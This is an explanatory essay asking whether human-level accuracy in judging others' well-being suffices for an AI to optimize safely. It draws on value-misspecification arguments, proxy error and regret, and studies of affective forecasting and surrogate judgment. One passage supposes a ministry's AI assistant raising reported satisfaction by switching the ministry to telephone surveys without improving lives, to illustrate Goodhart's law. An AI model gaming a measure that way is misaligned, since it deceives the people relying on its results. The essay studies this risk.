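# Is human-level accuracy in judging others' well-being enough for safe optimization?

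## What does the question ask, and how is accuracy measured?

People often have to decide what would be good for someone else. Parents do it for small children, doctors for unconscious patients, and officials for whole populations. AI systems do something similar when they advise users. All of them rely on estimates of another person's well-being, meaning how well that person's life goes for that person. These estimates contain errors, yet people mostly manage to look after one another. The question is whether the same accuracy would be enough for a machine to safely choose, from a very large number of possible actions, the one it estimates to be best.

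Suppose an AI assistant can estimate a stranger's wishes about as well as the stranger's spouse could. A woman who has lost her job asks it whether to accept a dull job offer or spend a year retraining, and it recommends retraining. Its advice may be wrong, as her husband's might be. But both options are ordinary, she can ignore the advice, and if the course goes badly she will notice and do something else.

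Now a labour ministry asks the same assistant to design the country's unemployment policy. The assistant generates a hundred thousand combinations of benefits, training courses, job placements and penalties, estimates how each would affect several million people, and recommends the one with the highest score. Its knowledge of people has not changed. But this policy may be unlike any that a government has tried, and if the assistant has misjudged it, the mistake affects everyone at once.

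### Where the question comes from

The worry is older than today's language models. In *Value is Fragile*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) argued that a future steered by almost the right values could still be nearly worthless. He imagined a mind that shares almost all human values but never gets bored, and so spends the rest of time replaying "a single highly optimized experience". In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) observed that GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones "with fidelity approaching an average human". He argued that programmers now had something they could query for the value of an outcome and could, in principle, give to another system as its goal. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about people.

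Barnett anticipated the objection that human-level judgment is too low a standard for a goal that a machine will optimize, and he called the demand for a higher standard unreasonable. As he read Yudkowsky's essays, Yudkowsky had asked only that a machine capture the judgments an ordinary person would make. Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) likewise disputes that small differences in values must end in catastrophe. Whether machines will obey anyone is a separate question from whether human-level estimates of what is good for people are good enough for a machine to act on faithfully. Ordinary people may well have the right judgments, but few have had their judgment tested by a search through a hundred thousand options.

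### Three senses of well-being

An accuracy figure means little until someone says what the judge was trying to estimate. Researchers measure well-being in at least three senses.

The first sense of well-being is momentary feeling. Researchers measure it by prompting people at random times of day, or with the Day Reconstruction Method, in which people go through the previous day activity by activity and rate how each one felt. The second is life satisfaction, a person's considered judgment of their life as a whole. Surveys usually measure it with a single question answered on a scale from 0 to 10. The third is preference fulfilment, or whether people get what they would choose. Researchers infer preferences from real or hypothetical choices, and work on AI relies heavily on this sense. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, found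 that most of them never define values and use preferences as a stand-in.

The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), which guides national statistical offices, divides the field slightly differently, into life evaluation, affect (feelings) and eudaimonia, the sense that one is living well and that what one does is worthwhile. Eudaimonia may not need separate treatment here, because Kapteyn, Lee and colleagues (2014) found in *Dimensions of Subjective Well-Being* that Americans' answers about whether their activities are worthwhile clustered with their answers about life satisfaction.

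Employed people can have higher well-being than unemployed people in one sense but not in another. In *Dissatisfied with Life but Having a Good Day*, Knabe, Rätzel and colleagues (2010) used the Day Reconstruction Method to compare the two groups. The employed were more satisfied with their lives and felt better than the unemployed during similar activities. But average feeling over the day, weighted by the time spent on each activity, did not differ between the groups, because the unemployed did more enjoyable things during the hours that the employed spent at work.

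To illustrate the arithmetic with invented figures, suppose an employed person spends eight hours at work, feeling 3 out of 6, and eight hours at leisure, feeling 5, for an average of 4. An unemployed person who spends all sixteen waking hours at leisure, feeling 4 throughout, has the same average, even though they enjoy each hour of leisure less than the employed person does.

British data fit the pattern. Hoang and Knabe, in *Time use, unemployment, and well-being*, found that unemployed people reported substantially lower life satisfaction, while employed people rated working among the least enjoyable things they did. Unemployed people also have an unsatisfied preference for work, almost by definition, since statisticians usually count people as unemployed only if they are looking for a job.

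So a welfare model that was perfectly accurate about feelings could give the ministry little reason to move people into jobs, while an equally accurate model of life satisfaction gave it a strong one. Similarly, Kapteyn and colleagues found that life evaluation rises strongly with income but found no consistent relation between income and daily feelings. In *The Measure Matters*, Dolan, Kudrna and Stone (2016) used time diaries from more than 20,000 Americans and found that even the ranking of age groups depends on the measure. Older people did better than the middle-aged on most measures, but not on how meaningful their activities felt at the time.

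### Scores, errors and regret

The term *welfare model* covers whatever a person or machine uses to estimate how good an outcome is for someone else. A husband's hunches are a welfare model, and so is a neural network. For any option *a*, the model yields a proxy score *U(a)*. The option also has a true value *V(a)*, which is how good it really is for the person in whichever sense is at issue. The error is the difference:

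error(*a*) = *U(a)* − *V(a)*

An optimizer is a person or system that searches the options and takes the one with the highest *U*. Optimization pressure is how hard it searches, for instance how many options it compares or how far it strays from ordinary behaviour. Regret is the true value that the person loses as a result. If *a\** is the option with the highest proxy score, then

regret = (highest *V* among the available options) − *V(a\*)*

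Suppose that, for the woman choosing between retraining and the dull job, retraining would really be worth 7 and the job 6. An assistant that scores them 6.5 and 6.8 makes errors of −0.5 and +0.8. It recommends the job, and the regret is 1. Another assistant scores them 3 and 2, both four points too low. It recommends retraining, and the regret is zero. Small errors can therefore do more harm than large ones if the small errors change the order of the options and the large ones fall equally on every option.

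### Relative and absolute accuracy

Psychologists make a similar distinction when they measure how accurate judges are. Relative accuracy is how well a judge's estimates track which cases are better or worse. Researchers usually report it as a correlation, where 1 means the estimates increase in a perfect straight line with the true values and 0 means the two have no linear relation. Absolute accuracy is how close the estimates are to the actual level. The table below uses invented numbers for three judges estimating the life satisfaction of four people.

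| | True value | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 5 | 2 | 7 | 6.2 |
| Tom | 6 | 3 | 6 | 6.4 |
| Ruth | 7 | 4 | 6 | 6.6 |
| Omar | 8 | 5 | 7 | 6.8 |
| Correlation with truth | | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Average size of error | | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Which judge is better depends on the decision. If a programme has one place for the least satisfied person, Judge A correctly picks Ines, and Judge B does not. If the programme should admit everyone below 5, nobody qualifies. Judge B gets this right, but Judge A admits three people.

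Judge C passes both tests but compresses the scale, estimating the gap between Ines and Omar at 0.6 points when it is 3. This error does harm only when someone has to weigh one kind of benefit against another. Language models make this type of mistake. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) compared four models' estimates of life satisfaction with survey answers. All four understated how steeply satisfaction rises with income and overstated how much lower it is among people who are unemployed or in poor health. A ministry that used such estimates without correcting them would tend to undervalue cash benefits and overvalue job placements, even if the models ranked individuals quite well.

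### What the judge compares

A correlation also depends on which cases are compared. A study can test whether the judge knows which people are better off than others, in which situations a given person is better off, or which of the options open to one person at one moment would turn out best. Most studies test one of the first two kinds of judgment, but an optimizer needs the third.

A judge can be good at comparing people's well-being and still be bad at comparing one person's options. Suppose the true values in the table are how satisfied the four people would be after taking a dull job. After retraining, Ines would be at 6, Tom at 5, Ruth at 8 and Omar at 7, so two of them gain a point and two lose one. A judge estimates the job outcomes perfectly and expects retraining to add half a point for everybody. Across the four people, this judge's estimates correlate 1.0 with the truth for the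 job and 0.6 for retraining, which would look impressive in a study of who is better off. But the judge advises all four to retrain, which is wrong for half of them, so the advice is no better than flipping a coin would be on average. Most of the correlation comes from knowing that Omar is generally more satisfied than Ines, which doesn't help decide what either of them should do.

Researchers favour the easier comparisons because the data for them can be collected. A survey covers many people and a diary covers many moments in one person's life, but nobody can live through both the job and the year of retraining from the same starting point. A randomized trial can show which option is better on average for a group, but not which is better for Tom. The nearest thing to the third comparison is a study in which a spouse guesses which of several options the person would pick. Such a study works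 only for the preference sense of well-being, and it covers only the handful of options the researchers thought of. The option an optimizer ranks highest may be nothing like them. Machine-learning researchers use the term "distribution shift" for this gap between the cases tested and the cases acted on.

### Self-report as a yardstick

All of this assumes that somebody knows *V*, but nobody observes it directly. For feelings and life satisfaction, the usual substitute is the person's own report. The OECD accepts no other source and tells statistical offices that one household member's answers about another's well-being are "not appropriate". Official practice therefore excludes from its data the kind of judgment whose accuracy is in question.

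But self-reports are noisy. Kapteyn and colleagues asked 3,938 Americans the same questions twice, 27 days apart on average. They treated each answer as a true value plus a random error, *y* = *y\** + *ε*, and measured reliability as the correlation between the two rounds. Reliability was 0.67 for a single question about satisfaction with life in general and 0.79 for the average of five related questions. It was 0.57 for how happy people had felt the day before and 0.45 for how anxious they had felt.

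These figures limit how accurate any judge can appear. If the errors are random and the true values don't change between rounds, even a perfect judge's estimates would correlate with the reports only at the square root of the reliability, about 0.82 for the single life-satisfaction question. A judge whose estimates correlated with the true values at 0.5 would score about 0.41. Some of what looks like poor judgment of others is therefore error in the reports. The correction is less safe for yesterday's feelings, because a low correlation between rounds partly reflects real changes in how people feel from day to day.

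Random error averages out over a large sample, and the OECD asks for at least 2,000 respondents. Differences in how people use the scale are harder to remove. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, gave about 3,350 online respondents questions designed to have the same objective answer for everyone. The respondents used the scales in substantially different ways, which correlated with demographic characteristics, so one group may have a higher average than another without being better off. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) examines whether a step from 3 to 4 represents as much well-being as a step from 7 to 8. This matters for the ministry's assistant because it adds up people's scores. A policy that raises a million people from 3 to 4 and lowers another million from 8 to 7 is neutral only if the steps are equal.

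The OECD (2025) still considers such reports useful. An annex to its guidelines reviews a prominent attack on the data and the rebuttals to it, and concludes that more than a decade of research supports using the data for policy. But that research mostly concerns people using the reports to learn something, and optimizing them requires a more reliable measure. For example, the OECD notes that respondents give higher answers on average by telephone than face to face. This is a shared bias, an error in the same direction for most people, which a larger sample doesn't remove. An assistant with the goal of raising average reported satisfaction could do so by having the ministry switch to telephone interviews, without improving anyone's life. Economists and AI researchers call this Goodhart's law: a measure tends to stop tracking its target once somebody optimizes the measure.

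## How well can people predict their own feelings?

Self-reports describe how people feel now or felt yesterday. A decision also requires an estimate of how they will feel later, under options they haven't tried, and the obvious way to get one is to ask them. The woman choosing between a dull job and a year of retraining will probably be asked by both her husband and her AI assistant. Psychologists call her prediction an affective forecast. It is often the best evidence anyone else has, so if she is wrong, her husband and the assistant will tend to be wrong in the same direction.

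People choose partly by predicting how they will feel, so their choices can reflect errors in those predictions. A welfare model built from a person's choices could therefore describe her preferences perfectly and still misjudge how she will feel.

### Overestimating the effect of events

The best-known finding about affective forecasts is that people overestimate how strongly, and for how long, events will affect them. Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998), in *Immune Neglect*, asked students at the University of Texas how happy they were in general, on a scale from 1 to 7. Students who had never been through a breakup predicted, on average, that they would rate their happiness at 3.89 two months after one. Students who had been through a breakup in the past two months averaged 5.42, slightly above the 5.27 of those who had never been through one. In the team's next study, answers to this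 question correlated at 0.86 with a life-satisfaction scale, so the question measures something closer to life satisfaction than to momentary feeling.

In the next study, assistant professors expected their happiness to average 5.90 over the first five years if they got tenure, a permanent university post, and 3.42 if they didn't. Former assistant professors at the same university reported 5.24 if they had got it and 4.71 if they hadn't. The expected gap was about 2.5 points and the actual gap about 0.5, though the 4.71 comes from only seven people who had recently missed out. Forecasts for the second five years were close to what people reported.

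Both studies compared some people's predictions with other people's feelings, and perhaps those who go through breakups are the ones who mind them least. So Gilbert and colleagues also followed 25 voters through the 1994 election for governor of Texas. Supporters of the losing candidate had predicted that their happiness a month later would be 4.07, but it was 5.33, no lower than before the vote. The winner's supporters were about as happy as they had expected. Across the three studies, people clearly overestimated the effect of bad events but barely overestimated the effect of good ones.

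When people exaggerate the effects of bad events more than those of good ones, a welfare model based on their forecasts will give too much weight to sparing people setbacks and too little to improving their lives. If they exaggerated everything by the same factor, their forecasts would still rank the options correctly. Most people share this bias, so the labour ministry could not remove it by surveying more people. People make similar mistakes when they judge life with an illness or disability.

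### Focalism and immune neglect

One proposed cause is focalism, in which people imagine the event on its own and forget that other things will fill their days. Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues (2000), in *Focalism*, asked 27 football fans at the University of Virginia how happy they would be the day after a match that was two months away. Some made the forecast straight away, and they expected a win to put them 1.43 points above their usual level on a 9-point scale. After their team won, they were 0.14 points below that level.

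The other fans first wrote down, hour by hour, how they would spend a day later in the term. They expected to be only 0.08 points above their usual level but were 0.54 points below it. With so few fans, the direct test of whether the diary made forecasts more accurate was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.10), although a narrower test of the predicted pattern was. In a separate study, fans listed what they had been thinking about on the Monday or Tuesday after a match. Only 3 of the 283 thoughts were about the match.

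Focalism can distort forecasts about both good and bad events, but immune neglect applies only to bad ones. People are good at finding reasons why a setback was unfair or didn't matter, and they fail to foresee that they will do this. Gilbert and colleagues tested the idea by having women apply for a job that paid $25. Half the applicants believed that one business student would decide alone, using barely relevant questions. The others believed that three students would ask relevant questions and turn down only applicants whom all three thought unfit. The researchers then told every applicant that she had been rejected.

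Thirty-nine of the women had predicted that ten minutes after a rejection they would be about 2 points below their starting level on a 10-point scale, whichever procedure they faced. The women who had faced the panel were actually down by 1.26 points, and those who had faced the lone student were back at their starting level.

This error is worse than general exaggeration, because the women didn't foresee which rejection would be easier to get over. An employment office that asked applicants which procedure would hurt less would have learned nothing useful. But a perfect forecaster of feelings would have recommended the arbitrary procedure. That is a reason not to optimize feelings alone.

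### Is the question to blame?

In a typical forecasting study, researchers ask people to imagine an event and then ask how happy they will be "in general". After the event, they ask how happy people are in general, without mentioning the event. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) argued in *Accuracy and Artifact* that most people take the first question to be about the event, so they predict how they will feel when thinking about it. The researchers then compare this prediction with people's overall mood.

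Three weeks before the 2008 presidential election, Levine and colleagues asked 394 American students how they would feel if Barack Obama won. Some predicted their happiness in general and others their happiness about the result, and the two groups gave almost the same answers. Among Obama's supporters, the averages were 7.43 and 7.50 out of 9. After the election, supporters of his opponent, John McCain, were much happier in general than they had predicted, but about as unhappy with the result as they had expected.

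The correlation between forecast and experience was 0.30 when people were later asked about their happiness in general and 0.89 when they were asked about their happiness with the election result. The higher figure is less impressive than it looks because it pools both candidates' supporters, and anybody could have predicted that Obama's supporters would be happier about his victory than McCain's.

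A second experiment concerned exam grades. Among students who did worse than they had hoped, those who had answered the usual question underestimated their general happiness by 1.94 points on a 9-point scale. Other students had first predicted how they would feel about the grade itself and said whether it would affect their overall mood, which made it clear that the next question was about their happiness in general. Their error was only 0.63. On average, they also predicted their feelings about the grade almost exactly, but the correlation between individual students' forecasts and their actual feelings about it was only 0.31, perhaps because "lower than expected" covered anything from a slight disappointment to a fail.

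Levine and colleagues then pooled 84 earlier studies. When researchers asked how people felt in general after a delay, people had overestimated the intensity of their feelings by 0.80 standard deviations, a large effect. When researchers asked how people felt about the event, or asked immediately afterwards, the average overestimates ranged from −0.01 to 0.37, and none differed significantly from zero.

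Gilbert and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection in 1998. They argued that someone who forgets that the event will not always be on their mind has made a real forecasting mistake, not one created by the wording of the question. Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that the new paper had left out contrary studies, classified studies badly, miscoded some of them and included experimental conditions designed to reduce the bias. After recoding, they put the overestimate at 0.50 when people were asked about the event immediately and 0.53 when they were asked about it later.

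Those two figures come from the rejoinder, *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013), by Levine, Lench and colleagues. They conceded that the recoding produced larger estimates but noted that the bias was still greatest when people were asked about their general feelings after a delay. They also reported a new experiment in which people predicted, on a 9-point scale, how bad they would feel after reading an article about a child's death. The average forecast was 4.92. Readers who rated their feelings immediately averaged 4.33, which was not significantly different. Readers who first watched a neutral two-minute video averaged 2.93.

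The dispute matters less for building a welfare model than its tone suggests. Both sides accept that people overestimate how much an event will change their overall mood. The ministry's assistant has to estimate how people will feel across all their hours, including when they aren't thinking about work. If a respondent describes only the hours when she is thinking about work, the assistant will overstate the effect of a job loss, whether she misread the question or misjudged her future. The exam experiment suggests an easy improvement. Asking about the event first and about life in general second removed about two thirds of the error.

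### Forecasts of ordinary days

Elections and breakups are rare, and most care for other people concerns smaller things. It also depends more on relative than on absolute accuracy. Mathieu and Gosling pooled earlier studies in 2012 and found that people tended to misjudge the level of their future feelings but had a rough idea of when those feelings would be stronger or weaker. The average correlation between forecast and experience, which Levine and colleagues cite, was 0.28 across 16 studies.

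*Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* (Moeck, Grewal and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of accuracy in two samples. The first was 209 adults in eastern Australia, most of them from the general public. They first predicted how they would feel over the next seven days. Then each evening they predicted, on a scale from 0 to 100, how strongly they would feel emotions such as relaxation, excitement, sadness and anxiety the next day. Their phones prompted them nine times a day to rate how they felt at that moment.

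The second sample was 69 Stanford students and alumni. Each morning for two weeks they named the thing they were least looking forward to that day and predicted how it would make them feel, on a scale from 1 to 5. In the evening they rated how it had made them feel. The table compares the Australians' forecasts with their ratings in the moment, and the Stanford forecasts with the evening ratings.

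| Forecast | Slope within a person | Slope between people | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next day, positive feelings | 0.26 | 0.83 | 3.3 points out of 100 |
| Next day, negative feelings | 0.25 | 0.79 | 5.7 out of 100 |
| Next week, positive feelings | (one forecast each) | 0.43 | 3.3 out of 100 |
| Next week, negative feelings | (one forecast each) | 0.40 | 16.0 out of 100 |
| Unpleasant event, positive feelings | 0.61 | 0.34 | −0.15 on a 1–5 scale |
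| Unpleasant event, negative feelings | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.16 on a 1–5 scale |

The Australians' next-day forecasts were slightly more accurate when compared with their evening summaries of the day. The within-person slopes rose to 0.31 for positive feelings and 0.27 for negative ones. The average overestimate fell to 2.1 points for positive feelings and disappeared for negative ones. When Moeck and colleagues compared weekly forecasts with people's summaries of the week, the forecast of negative feelings was still 8.1 points too high. Weekly forecasts also did not predict which people would give higher or lower summaries, although a programming error had reduced that comparison to 157 people.

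A within-person slope measures how much better a person actually feels on days when she expected to feel better than usual. With a slope of 0.3,

expected feeling = her average feeling + 0.3 × (her forecast − her average forecast)

Suppose a woman's positive feelings average 45 and her forecasts average 47. When she predicts 67 for the next day, 20 points above her average forecast, the best estimate of how she will feel is 45 + 0.3 × 20 = 51, so her forecast is 16 points too high. When she predicts 27, the best estimate is 39, so her forecast is 12 points too low. Across all days she overestimates by only 2 points, because most of these errors cancel. People can therefore have the small average errors shown in the table and still make large errors about days they expect to be unusually good or bad. An assistant that relied on her forecasts without correcting them would make its largest errors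 about the options she expected to make her feel best or worst.

The slope here is close to the correlation because forecasts and evening ratings varied by similar amounts from day to day. A correlation of about 0.3 means the forecasts account for roughly a tenth of the daily variation in how a person feels.

Poor self-knowledge explains only some of the variation. The rest comes from events that nobody could foresee the night before and from noise in the ratings. A rough correction for noise in the forecasts, using the reliabilities that Moeck and colleagues report, would raise the next-day slopes to about 0.44. But the assistant has only the noisy forecast, so the uncorrected slope is the relevant one. The slopes of 0.48 and 0.61 for unpleasant events suggest that people forecast their feelings better when they know which event they are forecasting about, though the Stanford sample was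 small and differed in other ways too.

For next-day forecasts, the slopes between people are much higher, at 0.79 to 0.93 depending on the comparison. People who expect more cheerful days than others generally have them but, as with Omar and Ines, knowing this helps little in choosing between one person's options. For unpleasant events, the between-person slopes were lower than the within-person slopes, so people don't always forecast differences between individuals better than changes in themselves.

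Even the within-person slopes concern different days, not different options for the same day, and people may be better or worse at comparing those.

### Asking a stranger instead

People might predict their feelings better by relying on someone who has already had the experience than by imagining it themselves. In *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (2009), Gilbert and three co-authors tested this with female students about to go on a five-minute speed date. As Time magazine described the design, some of the women saw the man's photograph and a short profile. The others saw only another woman's rating, from 1 to 100, of how much she had enjoyed a date with him. Those who saw only the rating predicted their own enjoyment more accurately.

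The same happened when students predicted how they would react to an evaluation by a peer. The experiments were small, with 25 people in the first and 88 in the second. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) put the gain in accuracy at 30 to 60 per cent. Both the participants and independent judges believed that the information about the event would have helped the participants more. So people are likely to resist the better method even when it is available.

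This is encouraging for outsiders who want to help, since they could predict a person's feelings more accurately than that person can. The woman considering retraining might learn more from people who have finished the course than from her own imagination, and her assistant could collect their reports.

But the method relies on people reacting alike. A single stranger's rating gives everyone the same forecast, which works for a date that most women would enjoy about equally but not for a course that would make Ruth more satisfied and Tom less. Reports from many people who resemble Tom would help, unless they chose the course for reasons that don't apply to him.

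The method also requires somebody who has been through the experience. Many people have retrained or taken a dull job, but nobody has lived under most of the hundred thousand policies that the ministry's assistant generates. The public and the officials can only imagine what life under those policies would be like.

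## How well can people judge others' well-being and predict their choices?

Caring for someone usually involves judging how they feel or what they want. A husband may wonder whether his wife is unhappy at work, or what she would want if she were too ill to speak. Psychologists test such judgments by comparing them with what the person being judged reports. Their accuracy depends heavily on what the judge has to estimate and whether the judge can ask the person.

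### Knowing who is better off

In the simplest test, people rate their own well-being and a relative, friend or spouse rates it separately. Schneider and Schimmack pooled such tests in a 2009 meta-analysis of 44 samples with 8,897 people. On average, the two ratings correlated at 0.42. They matched best for life satisfaction and general happiness, less well for pleasant feelings and worst for unpleasant ones. Agreement was higher for older people, and when researchers combined several informants' ratings or asked several questions instead of one.

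To see what a correlation of 0.42 means, imagine that a judge has to say which of two randomly chosen people is better off. If the estimates and the true values follow a joint normal distribution (the bell curve, in two dimensions), the chance of being right is

P(correct) = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

with the arcsine in radians. The judge is right whenever the difference between the two estimates has the same sign as the difference between the two true values. These differences have the same correlation, *r*, as the estimates and true values themselves, and the formula gives the chance that their signs match. With *r* = 0 the chance is 50%, and with *r* = 1 it is 100%. With *r* = 0.42 the arcsine is 0.433, so the judge picks the right person about 64% of the time.

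That figure is an average over easy and hard pairs. The judge is right about 57% of the time when one person's well-being is half a standard deviation above the other's, and only about 74% of the time even when the gap is two standard deviations, which is very large.

People aren't much better at ranking their own future days. Moeck and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.3 between how people predicted they would feel the next day and how they felt. This implies that someone comparing two of their own days in advance would pick the better one about 60% of the time.

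### Is the judge wrong, or the self-report?

The 64% figure measures judges against people's ratings of themselves, and random error in those ratings makes judges look less accurate than they are. Kapteyn and colleagues found a reliability of 0.67 for a single life-satisfaction question. Dividing the correlation of 0.42 by the square root of 0.67 gives a corrected correlation of 0.51 and a success rate of 67%. The correction is smaller for longer questionnaires.

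Self-ratings can also be wrong in ways that don't vary from day to day, as when someone describes everything in their life generously. Zou, Schimmack and Gere (2013), in *The Validity of Well-Being Measures*, tried to correct for this as well. They had 335 students at the University of Toronto and both of their parents rate their own and each other's well-being over the past six months. They then fitted a statistical model in which each rating combined the person's actual well-being, the rater's general tendency to be positive or negative, and noise.

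In this model, a close relative's ratings were about as accurate as people's ratings of themselves. Only about a third of the variation in a single rating from either source reflected real differences in well-being. A score combining several of a person's self-ratings correlated at 0.62 with the model's estimate of their well-being. If a relative does equally well, the formula gives a success rate of about 71%. Combining three informants would raise the correlation to 0.77 and the success rate to 78%.

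These higher figures depend on the model's strong assumption that whatever different raters agree on is true. If a father acts happier than he is and half believes it himself, his family may rate him as he rates himself, and the model will count their shared mistake as accuracy. Zou and colleagues also found signs that mothers and fathers made similar errors about their children, so a second parent's rating added less than an independent one would.

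Accuracy depends on how well the judge knows the person. *Would the Real Loneliness Please Stand Up?* (Mund, Maes and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier study of people with romantic partners. People's own reports of loneliness correlated at 0.37 with their friends' ratings, 0.43 with their parents' and 0.66 with their partners'. By the formula, friends would be right 62% of the time and partners 73%. Earlier research also found that parents and friends tended to underestimate how lonely people were, but partners did not.

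All of these figures concern differences between people, but a husband advising his wife about retraining needs to know how she reacts to particular things.

### Following someone's thoughts

The psychologist William Ickes developed a method for testing how well people follow each other's thoughts and feelings as they happen. A camera records two people talking alone in a room for six minutes. Each person then watches the recording separately, stops it wherever they remember having had a thought or feeling, and writes down what it was. On a second viewing, the recording stops at the moments the other person chose, and the viewer writes down their guess at what that person was thinking or feeling.

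Independent raters compare each guess with the original and give it two points if the content is essentially the same, one if it is similar and none if it is different. The accuracy score is the share of possible points earned. According to Ickes, strangers score about 20% on average, and close friends and married couples score 30 to 35%.

These scores are far below 64%, but the task is much harder. The judge has to work out what someone was thinking, not choose between two answers, so someone guessing would score close to zero. Hall notes that the method also solves the difficult problem of measuring sensitivity to others in a real interaction. Even so, friends and spouses miss most of what goes through each other's minds. If they look after each other well, it can't be because they follow each other's thoughts closely.

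### Imagining and asking

The usual advice for understanding someone better is to imagine their perspective. In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) described tests of this advice to 336 people, and 68% expected it to improve accuracy. The researchers then ran 25 experiments. In the first 15, participants tried to recognize emotions from strangers' faces, eyes or postures, or to spot fake smiles and lies. Those told to imagine the other person's perspective did slightly worse than those given no such instruction, by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

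The next nine experiments are more relevant, because recognizing a posed expression has little to do with knowing what is good for someone. In most of them, people predicted the tastes and opinions of a partner or a stranger. Imagining the other person's perspective again did not improve accuracy overall, and it slightly reduced accuracy on one of the three measures.

In two of these experiments, people predicted how much their romantic partner liked each of 37 activities, such as playing tennis, going to a pub and doing the dishes. Those who received no advice did fairly well, with predictions that correlated with their partner's ratings at 0.64 on average in one experiment and 0.68 in the other. At that level of accuracy, they would correctly guess which of two activities their partner preferred about 73% of the time.

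An optimizer needs this kind of comparison, between different options for one person. But people can be partly accurate without knowing anything about their partner, since almost everybody prefers going to the pub to doing the dishes. Opinions are harder to guess. In another experiment, people's predictions of how far a partner would agree with statements such as "I have somewhat old-fashioned tastes and habits" correlated with the partner's answers at only 0.33, compared with 0.07 for predictions about strangers.

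In the last experiment, one member of each of 104 couples predicted how the other would respond to 20 statements of this kind. Some predictors received no particular advice. Others spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it. The rest spent five minutes asking their partner about half or all of the statements. The partner answered aloud, so the predictor still had to guess the exact number the partner would later choose on a 7-point scale.

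| What the predictor did | Correlation with partner's answers | Exactly right, out of 20 | Thought they got exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever seemed best | 0.50 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 0.39 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half the statements | 0.65 to 0.66 | 6.4 to 7.4 | 13.5 to 14.5 |
| Asked about all the statements | 0.81 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Roughly speaking, someone following their own judgment would know 67% of the time which of two statements their partner agreed with more. Someone who had asked their partner about all the statements would know 80% of the time. But every group greatly overestimated how many answers it had got right, and people's confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy. A husband who is guessing may feel about as sure as one who has asked, so he may not realize that he needs to ask.

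People who asked about half of the statements became more accurate about that half, but did no better on the other half than people who hadn't asked anything. The statements came from a set designed to be unrelated to one another, whereas in ordinary life one answer often gives a clue to another. Still, the result suggests a limit on what an optimizer can learn by asking. The labour ministry's assistant could ask people about benefits and training courses they know, but it can't ask each of them about a hundred thousand combinations. For most of its options, it would have to infer their wishes from their answers to other questions.

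People also become better at judging someone's feelings after they watch several videos of her and learn what she actually felt. Couples get this kind of feedback every day, which may explain how they manage with imperfect first guesses.

### Choosing for a patient who cannot answer

When a patient is too ill to make decisions, doctors usually turn to a surrogate, in most cases a relative, who decides on the patient's behalf. American surrogates are supposed to make the choice the patient would have made.

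Researchers can't check a surrogate's choice against the current wishes of an unconscious patient, so they use imagined cases. In one, the patient has been in a coma for a few months after a stroke and will probably not wake up. People who are well enough to answer say whether they would want doctors to try to revive them if their heart stopped in that situation, and their surrogates separately predict the answer. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled 16 studies of this kind, with 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates predicted correctly 68% of the time.

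Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than those the law would have appointed, and surrogates who had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand were no more accurate than those who hadn't. The second finding is puzzling if asking people improves accuracy as much as the experiment with couples suggests. Perhaps asking helped the couples more because they discussed the exact statements a few minutes before the test. A surrogate who talked with the patient years earlier about not wanting to be a burden may still not know whether the patient would want antibiotics for pneumonia while in a coma.

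The evidence that discussion doesn't help is also weaker than it first appears. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review of similar studies, includes two that suggest it does help. In one, with 50 pairs, earlier discussion was associated with a 29% increase in accuracy. In the other, with 60 pairs, surrogates who listened to the patient discuss their values with a researcher were more accurate than those who didn't.

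*Do surrogates predict patient preferences more accurately after a physician-led discussion* (Martins, Sousa and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomized trial with 58 pairs of patients and surrogates in a Portuguese palliative care service. A doctor discussed the patient's recorded wishes with half of the pairs and only the patient's symptoms with the others. A month later, agreement between patients and surrogates had improved on 8 of 12 questions in the first group and 3 of 12 in the second. The differences were not statistically significant, but a trial with 29 pairs in each group could easily miss a useful effect.

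More recent data show the same overconfidence as the experiment with couples. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) compared 667 Swiss people's beliefs about their partners' end-of-life wishes with what the partners reported. More than 80% felt that they knew these wishes rather well or very well, but between 35% and 81% were right, depending on the wish. On average, they gave their partner's exact answer on a four-point scale of importance for 5.1 of 11 wishes, and correctly judged whether their partner thought a wish was important or unimportant for 8.6. Still, people who felt they knew their partner's wishes tended to be more accurate.

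### Projecting one's own wishes

When people don't know what someone else wants, they often project, assuming it is what they would want themselves. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 British people in relationships to imagine needing a burdensome treatment that might save their life but might also leave them bedbound or unaware. The chance of success varied from 90% to 10%. On average, people predicted that their partner would accept about the same odds as they would themselves.

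But projection isn't always a mistake, because people tend to choose partners who resemble them. In a 1987 study by Hoch, which Eyal and colleagues cite, married people would have predicted each other's preferences more accurately if they had given their own answers every time. Discouraging projection may not help, either. In one of Eyal and colleagues' experiments, when people tried to imagine their partner's view, the correlation between their predictions and their own opinions fell from 0.57 to 0.37. The correlation between their predictions and the partner's actual opinions hardly changed, from 0.48 to 0.46, so whatever they relied on instead of their own opinions was no more accurate.

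Projection works less well when the judge and the other person have little in common. An official who assumes that unemployed people want what the official would want is less likely to be right than a husband who makes the same assumption about his wife.

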